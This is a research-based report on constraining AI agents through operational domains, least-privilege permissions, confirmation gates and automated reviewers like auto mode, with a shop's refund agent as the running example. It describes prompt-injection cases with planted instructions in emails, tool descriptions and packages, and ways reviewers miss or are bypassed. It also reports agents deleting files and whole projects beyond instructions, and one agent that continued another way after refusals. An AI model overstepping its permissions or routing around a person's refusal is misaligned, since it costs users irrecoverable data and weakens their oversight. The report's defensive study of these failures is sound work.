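Driving is messier than the comparison sometimes assumes. Shakeri notes that the possible traffic situations are endless, and ISO admits that no domain will cover them all. But a car can sense many of the relevant conditions, and it can often brake for a strange object it can't identify. By contrast, two emails can match in language, length and sender but contain quite different requests, and an agent that misunderstands one may not notice anything strange about it.

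Bensalem and colleagues conclude that nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time. They also distinguish two kinds of drift. In the first, the surroundings move away from the tested conditions, as Yue's did. In the second, the surroundings stay the same, but the model, whose output is partly random, produces a plan nobody has seen before. Checking the domain's conditions catches only the first kind.

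The problem is worse on platforms where staff build their own agents. Hsu and colleagues describe such a platform at the payments company Stripe, which connects an agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. They call the domain of such platforms "open by construction" and argue that a single reliability claim for a whole platform would be too broad to mean anything.

One reply is to limit the agent's tools instead of trying to list every situation. This fits Safin and Balta's view that an agent with little power can have high autonomy. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so a read-only tool would have been enough and would have protected her inbox. Hsu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to platforms, which would guarantee a limit on what any agent built on them can do. Testers would then try to get an agent past that limit, and a single success would disprove the guarantee.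 Limiting tools is the most convincing of the replies because it doesn't depend on predicting what people will write. It isn't enough for the shop, though, because an agent that handles refunds has to be able to pay them.

Another reply is to derive the boundary from data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) treats each recorded situation as a point and scores new situations by how close they are to the recorded ones. Anything below a threshold is outside the domain, and a falling score can trigger a warning before the system leaves it. The method can also capture combinations of conditions. Suppose the shop's records include large refunds for long-standing customers but only small ones for new customers. Separate limits on refund size and account age would also allow large refunds for new customers, which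 the shop has never tested.

They tried this on simplified versions of a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. In one test, they removed a region from the data and checked how often each method wrongly counted points from that region as inside the domain. A convex hull, the tightest simple outline around the remaining data, made this error 54.7% of the time. Their method made it 4.2% of the time, or 0.55% after they gave it examples from the forbidden region. However, with the threshold set to exclude about a tenth of situations like the recorded ones, their method recognised only 59% of the test points that belonged to the vertical system's domain, and 46% for the horizontal system. The recordings did not cover large parts of either domain.

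Such a boundary would probably have flagged Yue's main inbox as far larger than anything in the test, provided that someone had recorded inbox size. But Christensen and colleagues point out that it shows where data are plentiful, not where the system is safe. It also needs conditions expressed as numbers, and turning an email's meaning into numbers would take another trained model. Christensen and colleagues avoided trained detectors because a detector would need its own assurance and even its own domain.

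A domain can also include how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026) shows why in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, using the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86%. With the actual proportions in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. All three tests cover the same list of conditions, so the list alone doesn't determine how accurate the system will be in use. Yue's test had a similar but more extreme flaw, because it seems to have included no large inboxes, although she wanted the agent to manage one. Frequencies help much less against fraud, since a thief can choose the rare email that the agent handles badly and send it repeatedly.

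The last response is for the agent to refuse work outside the tested conditions. For high-stakes uses, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) favors an agent that abstains or asks for clarification over one that is confidently wrong. This suits refunds, where asking takes a clerk a few minutes. But the agent may not detect that it has left its domain, and Yue's agent lost its instruction to ask. Refusal is more dependable when separate software triggers it by checking the order value or the number of messages.

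The shop can test that part with fairly little effort. ISO recommends testing cars both inside and outside their domain, to make sure that nobody can use them outside it. The shop could send its agent an email in German, a request about a £300 order and a conversation of 500 messages, and check that each one reaches a clerk before any money moves. It should also interrupt a few test refunds halfway and see whether the clerk can tell what has already happened.

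## Least-privilege permissions

An agent that handles refunds needs to be able to pay them, but it doesn't need access to payroll or the shop's bank login. Withholding that access follows the computer security principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error.

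They paired it with two other rules that matter for agents. One is to check every access. The other is to refuse access by default and list what is allowed. If the shop forgets to list something the agent needs, the work stops and somebody soon complains, whereas nobody may notice a forgotten prohibition until the damage is done.

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its job requires, however skilled it is. Even a flawless agent that handles a shop's refunds shouldn't have access to payroll. The agent's competence should determine which jobs the shop gives it, and each job then determines the permissions. Permissions are therefore the part of an agent's autonomy that depends least on estimates of its competence.

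### Why agents are harder to restrict than ordinary programs

An agent's permissions are harder to list in advance than a payroll program's, because the payroll program goes through the same steps every month while the agent works out its steps as it goes. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must summarise the user's recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. Permissions fixed beforehand would either leave out Slack and block the task, or include everything an email might ask for. One of the recent messages also contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and this instruction reaches the agent in the same way as Alice's genuine request.

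Tools also come in bundles that mix harmless powers with harmful ones. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Programs that offer tools in this format are called MCP servers. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), the official server for GitHub, where programmers store their code, offers over 90 tools, some of them high-risk. Most programs that connect agents to such servers give users no easy way to select only the safe ones. If a provider adds a tool for deleting projects, agents connected to its server usually gain access to it without anyone's approval.

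The permissions online services offer can be just as coarse. Many use OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on someone's account without knowing the password. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth permission covers a type of operation, such as making transfers, rather than the particular transfer the user wants. An agent with permission to pay a £60 electricity bill may therefore be able to send £600 to a stranger.

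Sometimes it isn't clear which set of permissions is the smallest. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, found that 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar are available through more than one permission. Their software picks the combination that unlocks the fewest operations. This is workable, but by default it gives reading a calendar the same weight as deleting one.

Agents can't be relied on to choose a weaker tool when it is enough, so something outside the model has to limit which tools they can use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents used a more powerful tool than they needed over 30% of the time.

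### From a tool call to allow, ask or deny

Progent puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint is ordinary code with no language model in it, so text that fools the agent can't talk its way through. If the shop used it, a £35 refund would go like this:

1. The agent produces a request with the name of the refund tool and its arguments, which are the order number, the amount and where to send the money.
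2. Progent intercepts the request before it reaches the refund system and finds the rules for that tool.
3. It tries the rules that forbid something, such as any refund to a new bank account. If one matches, it blocks the request.
4. Otherwise it tries the rules that allow something, such as refunds of up to £100 to the original card. If one matches, the request goes through unchanged.
5. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the request.

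When Progent blocks an action, the shop can have it stop the agent, ask a person to decide, or return an error message so that the agent can try another way.

Writing such rules for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model also proposes changes as the work goes on. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares each new set of rules with the old one. The new rules take effect at once unless they permit an action that the old ones didn't, in which case they need approval. In Alice's email example, adding Slack needs approval, but limiting Slack messages to the user's own account does not. Even if the planted instruction affects the rules the model writes, it can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed.

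Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both, the agents completed about as many of their proper tasks as before. These figures assume a careless user who approves every widening of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each widening on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes widened permissions, so most changes needed no review.

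Those tests used GPT-4o, an old model. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the attacks on its own, but adding Progent still cut their success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. With better models, a checkpoint has fewer attacks to stop, but these results don't suggest that it becomes redundant.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check each call and its arguments, so an agent with a refund tool could refund £35 or £3,500.

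### What the rules can refer to

MiniScope uses the OAuth permissions that services already offer. It works out which ones the agent's plan requires, asks the user for any that are missing and keeps the real login details away from the agent. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts MCP servers. Each server starts with no access and gets only the files, network addresses and settings on its list. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules that combine an event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can make a transfer to anyone outside the family wait for the user's confirmation.

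| System | What a rule covers | Possible rule for the shop | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A tool and its arguments | Allow refunds up to £100 | The agent refunds £90 to a customer who is owed nothing |
| MiniScope | A service's OAuth permissions | Allow reading email but not deleting it | The agent reads email that has nothing to do with the task |
| AgentBound | Files, network addresses and settings | Let the order server contact only the order database | The server sends that database a harmful command |
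| AgentSpec | An event and a condition | Ask before paying a supplier who isn't on the list | The agent pays a listed supplier twice |

As the last column shows, none of the four can stop a harmful action that fits the rules. AgentBound added less than a millisecond to each operation and blocked all nine attacks that tried to reach files or addresses that weren't permitted. But it could not stop an attack in which a doctored tool description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfers still went through a permitted service.

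The published results don't show which of AgentSpec, MiniScope and AgentBound works best. AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code from running. MiniScope slowed agents by 1–6%, and its tests measured how small the permissions were rather than how many attacks succeeded. Neither MiniScope's evaluation nor AgentBound's shows how often agents still finish their work under the restrictions, which an organization would want to know before installing either.

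### Being able to, being told to and being asked to

Many people use instructions as if they were permissions, but nothing enforces an instruction. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found that 16 let users limit what the agent can reach. For finer rules, products often rely on files of plain-language instructions, which work only if the agent obeys them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) draws the same lesson from Yue's deleted emails.

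Permissions also tend to allow more than the user has authorized. An agent that can write to a folder can usually delete every file in it, even if the user only asked it to rename one.

*Beyond OAuth* tries to close this gap by turning each request into permission for just the operations it implies. In tests on AgentDojo and on an OpenClaw agent, the method allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may produce a broader permission than the user intended. "Refund order 4471" is easy to translate into a permission, but a busy owner would probably type something closer to "Sort out the complaint from Mrs Jones", which is harder to translate.

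### What 290 reports of file damage show

People have lost many files because agents could do things their users didn't want. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. They found 205 on GitHub's issue pages and the rest on social media, product forums, blogs and a database of software vulnerabilities. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Harm was confirmed in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that wasn't shown to have hurt anyone. The collection can't show how often agents damage files, because people don't report the times when nothing goes wrong.

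The most common contributor was the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. It was a factor in 218 reports, while the model's mistakes were a factor in 168 and the user's approvals in 105. Many reports involved more than one of these factors.

Harnesses often failed because their rules covered the wrong thing. In 77 reports, the rules applied to the built-in file tools but not to the command line, where an agent can run almost any program. An agent that couldn't open a file with the built-in tool could print it from the command line. Some harnesses try to block dangerous commands, but there are too many ways to do the same thing to block them all. Blocking `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop an agent from deleting them with a line of Python.

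Some of the models' small mistakes had large effects. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. Other agents overreached. One should have deleted only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. In 56 reports the model failed to follow an explicit instruction, and in 28 of those the instruction had dropped out of its context, as Yue suspected hers had. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved losses that the user couldn't recover.

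Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the disk. Its rules apply to files and folders, whichever command the agent uses. For each file or folder, the user can allow all access, require approval for all access, require approval only for changes, allow only reading, or deny all access. Changes wait in a holding area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and go back to an earlier state.

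YoloFS was tested on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in 10 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in 8. It mistook the damage for normal behaviour in the remaining 3, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS kept the success rate about the same (99% against 98%) and reduced interruptions from an average of 0.9 per task to 0.4.

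The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so damage was easier to spot than it would be in a real project. Holding changes back also can't stop an agent from reading a password and sending it to someone, which can't be undone, so YoloFS has to block some reads in advance.

### Permissions for the shop's agent

Suppose the shop pays ten refunds on a normal day, or about £400. It could cap each refund at £100 and the daily total at £600. At a 1% error rate, the agent loses about £4 a day, and the cap hardly affects that. But the cap limits the loss on the worst day to £600, whatever the agent's error rate, and even if it is following a thief's instructions. Without a cap, the shop could lose everything in the account.

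The cap resets every morning, so the worst possible loss also depends on how soon somebody notices. If the owner checks the refunds only once a week, the loss could reach £4,200. The daily total also has to come from the refund system or the bank, because a rule like Progent's can compare a single refund with a limit but doesn't keep a running total.

A cap high enough to allow supplier payments wouldn't give much protection, since one mistake costs £5,000. The shop can instead let the agent read invoices and prepare payments without letting it send them. If the shop does let the agent send payments, it should restrict them to a list of accounts that the agent can't edit. A payment to false bank details from an email would then fail even if the agent accepted them. The list wouldn't stop the agent from paying a genuine supplier twice, but the shop is more likely to get money back from a genuine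 supplier than from a fraudster.

An agent with read-only access to every order can't alter the records, but if it can also send email, it can leak the customer list. The shop could let the agent see only the orders of the customer who wrote in, and reply only to that customer's address.

The agent's access should also expire. Saltzer and Schroeder described passwords with an expiry date or a limited number of uses, which make a stolen password useful for less time. *CreepScope* (2026) argues that checking each of an agent's actions doesn't ensure least privilege over time, because permissions can outlast the task that needed them. MiniScope discards a session's permissions when the session ends, unless the user has chosen "Always allow". The shop could grant access to the refund system for one conversation and have it expire after an hour. It would still need the cap, since a thief could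 take £600 in the first minute. It is safer still to keep the most dangerous logins from the agent altogether. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons.

None of these limits relies on the agent's record, so they still work if good performance in easy conditions doesn't carry over to harder ones. This makes them especially useful for new agents, which have short records. But someone has to set the limits correctly, and the agent must have no way to change them. Limits also can't make a poor agent worth using, though they can reduce the harm it does. For example, a cap would reduce the shop's losses from an agent that got half its refunds wrong.

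### What the limits cost

Tight permissions also block legitimate work. If refunds triple after Christmas, the £600 cap stops the agent halfway through the day, and a clerk handles the rest while customers wait. The owner can raise the cap for January but must remember to lower it afterwards. Wang, Li and Tian found that agent products have no good way to do this, so permissions tend to grow with every "always allow" and never shrink.

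Rules that get in the way too often may fail to protect anything. Rigid policies contributed to 130 of the 290 file reports, some because they were too loose and others because they were so strict that users got around them. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Asking the user whenever a permission is missing can also cause frequent interruptions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation for between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on the type of user.

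Someone also has to keep the rules up to date as tools and prices change. Language models can draft them, but the drafts need checking. For AgentBound, a model listed the access that popular MCP servers require, and 17 of the 21 developers who judged their own server's list accepted it unchanged. AgentSpec's best machine-written rules for robots caught only 71% of the hazards. A small shop may have nobody who can find the other 29%, which is a reason to prefer a few simple limits, such as a spending cap and a list of allowed payees, to a long set of complex ones.

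*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging permission systems by the legitimate actions they block and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. The shop can estimate how many legitimate refunds its proposed rules would block by applying them to last year's refunds before it adopts them. If the £600 cap would have interrupted work on six days, all around Christmas, the owner can decide whether limiting losses to £600 a day is worth six days of extra work for a clerk.

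## Confirmation gates and irreversible actions

Permissions limit how much the shop's agent can lose, but within those limits it can still pay a false invoice or email the wrong customer. Confirmation gates can catch such mistakes before they happen. Wang and colleagues found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they surveyed. Each check takes time and attention, so the shop can't sensibly gate every action, and the obvious ones to gate are those it can't undo.

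### What it takes to undo an action

Reversibility is a matter of degree that depends on how much it costs and how long it takes to undo an action's effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four kinds. Some change nothing outside the agent, some have an exact opposite that cancels them, and some allow only a remedy, such as cancelling a booking for a fee. The rest are irreversible because no remedy exists or it costs too much. *POLAR* (2026) gives each action a graded score.

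Four of the shop's possible mistakes show how much the answer can vary:

| Mistake | How to undo it | Cost and time | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Restore the backup | A few minutes | Any work since the last backup is gone |
| Refunding the wrong customer | Ask for the money back | Days, and the customer may refuse | A £40 loss and some bad feeling |
| Sending a wrong email | Send a correction | A minute | The recipient has read the first email |
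| Leaking a password | Change the password | Minutes, once somebody notices | A thief has whatever the password gave access to |

Undoing an action is different from undoing its consequences. Changing a leaked password stops anyone from using it again, but a thief who has already used it to copy the customer list still has the list. If the agent leaks the list itself, changing a password doesn't help. A thank-you note sent to the wrong customer can't be unsent either, but it does no harm that needs undoing.

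The same action can fall into different classes depending on its consequences. *Revisable by Design* treats a sent email as an action that a correction can make up for. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification similarly, but lists completed financial settlements as irreversible. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong opening hours, but not if it gave one customer's address to another.

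Reversibility also depends on who is trying to undo the action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) defines it by what the person or program that acted can restore or compensate for with the means available to it. If only the hosting company can reach the backups, an agent that deletes a file can't restore it, and the owner may have to wait for the company to do so.

Some actions become harder to reverse over time. A payment scheduled for tomorrow is easy to cancel today but may be very hard to recover next week. The shop can therefore make some actions more reversible by delaying them. For example, it could hold all outgoing payments until five o'clock, though this helps only if somebody checks the list before then.

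*Can You Undo It?* proposes a gate that sorts tool calls into five classes by how recoverable their effects are, and asks for confirmation in three of them by default. It treats reversibility separately from how much harm the action could do and whether the user authorized it. All three matter, because a gate based on reversibility alone would stop every thank-you note, which can't be unsent but is unlikely to do harm.

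### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *r* the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a gate, the shop expects to lose *p* × *L* on each action. The gate prevents a share *r* of that loss, so it pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

A 50-pence check saves an average of £6.80 on a £5,000 payment but only about 5 pence on a £40 refund, given the shop's 1% error rate and the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers. At these rates, a check breaks even when a mistake costs about £370. The testers were reviewing a coding agent's commands, so their catch rate is only a placeholder until the shop has its own.

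Reversibility affects the calculation through *L*, the loss that remains after any attempt to undo the mistake. Suppose the agent pays a genuine supplier £5,000 twice. The shop has a 90% chance of recovering the extra payment for £20 of office work, and otherwise loses all of it. The expected loss is £518, and the check saves only about 70 pence. If the money goes to a fraudster and the chance of recovery is 10%, the expected loss is about £4,500 and the check saves about £6.10. So it makes sense to check payments to new accounts much more carefully than payments to old ones.

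The cost *c* includes both the clerk's time and the cost of wrongly stopping good actions. If the clerk wrongly holds up one good payment in 50, and each delay costs £10 in late fees and apologies, that adds 20 pence to the cost of each check.

Each check also leaves the reviewer with less attention for other checks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares a system that asks its reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about 500. The second may be less safe, because by the three-hundredth harmless request its reviewer is tired and used to clicking "Approve".

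Suppose the shop's clerk checks a week's 50 refunds in one sitting before checking a supplier payment. If the clerk's catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, as the testers' did over a long session, checking the payment would save £2.50 instead of £8.50. The 50 refund checks would save about £3 in total and cost £25 in clerk time. Gating the refunds would waste money and make the payments less safe.

The formula is a poor guide to catastrophic losses. Suppose that each time the agent tidies the accounts, it has one chance in a million of causing a £1 million loss, which would close the shop. The expected loss is £1, so a check that catches 13.6% of such mistakes saves 14 pence on average and isn't worth the 50 pence it costs. But the expected loss would be the same if the agent lost £1 every time, which the shop could easily survive. Nobody can measure a chance that small, and if it were really one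 in 10,000, the check would save £13.60. For losses like this, it is better to remove the permission that makes them possible, or at least to require a careful check whatever the expected saving.

### How many mistakes people catch

Anthropic's study is the largest experiment here, and its design affects how far the shop can rely on the result. Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which gave them coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved the planted command.

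Auto mode, the company's automated reviewer, blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Adding the testers as a second check behind auto mode would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. Still, the 97% approval rate in real work suggests that something similar happens there, although most of those prompts are probably harmless and should be approved.

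Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm, and people who had turned on auto mode may have been doing different work.

Two surveys from late 2026 suggest why the catch rate is low. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% had become less careful over time and 21% approved by default. One interviewee said careful checking defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

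Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that developers who review code carefully don't necessarily take the same care when approving an agent's actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, not a significant difference.

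Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review approval requests less closely. These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar command quickly can be reasonable, but the findings suggest that telling staff to be careful won't be enough.

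### Automated reviewers

Auto mode uses a language model to judge actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version, which worked like this:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go straight through. So do edits to files inside the project.
2. For other actions, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might talk it into approving, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions.
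3. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first pass blocks the action, a second pass reasons about the same material and decides.
5. If the second pass blocks it too, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions in a sample of ordinary work, and the second pass cut this to 0.4%. But the two passes together missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic had only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could be quite different.

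In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. This fits an argument by Wang and colleagues for keeping people involved. An automated reviewer has to infer what the user wants from what they wrote, which sometimes leaves out the deciding fact. A shop owner may know that "sort out the Jones account" doesn't mean closing it, but a model can only guess.

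In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to test auto mode. In each, the goal was clear but the exact target, the reach of the action or its risk was not. They judged 253 of the resulting actions individually and found that auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized. This was partly because 37% of all the actions were file edits, which auto mode doesn't check. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions that auto mode did check, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

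Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because they chose unusually ambiguous requests. Their test also dates from April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Together, the results suggest that auto mode is good at stopping clearly dangerous commands and much worse at judging whether a vague request covers a particular action.

Assume that it costs the shop 50 pence for a clerk to sort out each wrongly blocked refund. With an 89% catch rate and 0.4% of good refunds blocked, an automated reviewer would save about 36 pence per refund and cost about 0.2 pence in wrong blocks. At the rates for ambiguous requests, it would save about 12 pence and cost about 16. The reviewer could therefore be worth using for clear-cut requests but not for ambiguous ones.

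Auto mode is nevertheless the default in Anthropic's coding agent on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. He worries more about attackers who plant instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a software package might tell the agent to fetch some files before running its tests, using a program that steals the user's data. The command would look harmless, and Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it.

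Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions, and none of the firm's 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. Because this left the reviewer almost nothing to stop, the test shows more about the models than about the reviewer.

A later experiment came closer to Willison's example. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks an agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a reviewer that sees only the command can't tell them apart. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

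Their own system, Caper, lets the command run before anyone judges it:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment and cuts off the network.
2. It runs the command there and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted.
3. It gives a short report of these effects to a language model, which compares them with what the user asked for.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. If not, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

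Replacing auto mode's reviewer in Claude Code with Caper reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%, with the same agent and judging model. A separate version of Caper blocked only 1% of the safe twins, but the same model blocked 62% of them without the report of effects. Prompting the model to predict the effects didn't help, because it remained too uncertain to allow the safe commands.

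Wu, Chen and colleagues were testing their own product too. They used an OpenAI model as the judge in both systems, so auto mode might do better with the model Anthropic uses. An attacker who knew about Caper could write a tool that runs harmlessly the first time and does damage later.

Caper works only for effects that stay inside the copy. A shop can't try out a real payment and then restore the bank to its earlier state, so it needs to show the reviewer the likely consequences in advance.

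### Rules written in advance

Letting people decide beforehand can also reduce the number of prompts. Yan tested this with 113 people without a software background, who each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which overstepped its role, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the person. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

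The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for those who approved every action and 54% for those with the automated reviewer. The gap between writing rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between writing rules and automated review did not. All three groups completed nearly all the actions the task required.

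The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which put off the decision until the day itself, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133, and the other 15 went ahead under an "allow" rule. Every action that read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

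Rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them. People in all three groups felt equally in control.

The automated reviewer also did better than its result suggests. It sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked them instead, none would have got through.

But some of those approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that would do little harm. When a person knowingly agrees to an extra action like this, it arguably becomes part of what the assistant is authorized to do, so the blocking rate is hard to read as a measure of safety. The study was also a simulation with no real money or messages at stake.

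It isn't clear why people with rules approved more of what they saw. Perhaps writing "ask" made them feel they had already been careful. The comparison is also not quite fair, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a kind of action didn't see those prompts. For the shop, the lesson is that an "ask" rule relies on someone paying attention when the prompt appears. A rule such as "never pay an account that isn't on the list" doesn't depend on that.

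### Building a gate that works

A good gate seldom interrupts people. The shop can use the break-even loss of about £370 as a starting point. It can let refunds through, send larger payments to a person, and block whatever it would never approve. If the owner keeps approving the same kind of request, the shop should check whether those approvals were correct before removing the gate, because Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

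The few prompts that remain should show what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send the auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks the user for approval to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

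Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, using one of four kinds of confirmation prompt. When the prompt gave only a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log cut it to 33%. It fell to 24% when the prompt also stated the combined effect, for example that an attachment came from raw invoices and would go to the auditor. With so few people, the drop from 33% to 24% is uncertain, but the overall drop from 55% to 24% is large.

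With better prompts, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved 86% of the legitimate requests instead of 92%. For a £5,000 payment, raising the catch rate from 45% to 76% would save about £15 more per check. The better prompts are therefore worth using unless each wrongly refused payment costs the shop more than about £250. In a real office the catch rates would probably be lower, because half the requests in the study were malicious and people check more carefully when they expect trouble.

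In the developer survey, people who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were also less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without checking, including destructive commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that such a comparison gives people something concrete to check. For a supplier payment, the equivalent would be the name on the account, whether the bank details have changed since the last payment, and whether the shop has already paid that invoice. Software should take these facts from the bank and the order records, because a description written by the agent could repeat its mistake.

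The shop can also ask for approval of a whole plan. Users reject 39% of plans in Claude Code, but sometimes only because they would prefer a different one, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch. Still, plans seem to suit the kinds of problems people are good at noticing. In the developer survey, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task and 51% because it had changed more than they asked, while only 34% mentioned a risky command. An owner, for example, can see at once that a plan includes a supplier the shop is in dispute with.

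Approving a plan doesn't make every later step safe. "Pay this month's invoices" may be a good plan even if one invoice is false. The owner could approve the plan at the start, let software compare each payment with it, and look again only when a payment is large or differs from the plan. The approval should cover the exact account and amount, so that a change to either triggers a new check.

Users also need a way to make clear what a refusal means. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. Trying another way can be helpful, and auto mode encourages it. But an owner who refuses a request to pay an invoice may mean "use the other account" or "don't pay this supplier at all", so the prompt should offer both answers.

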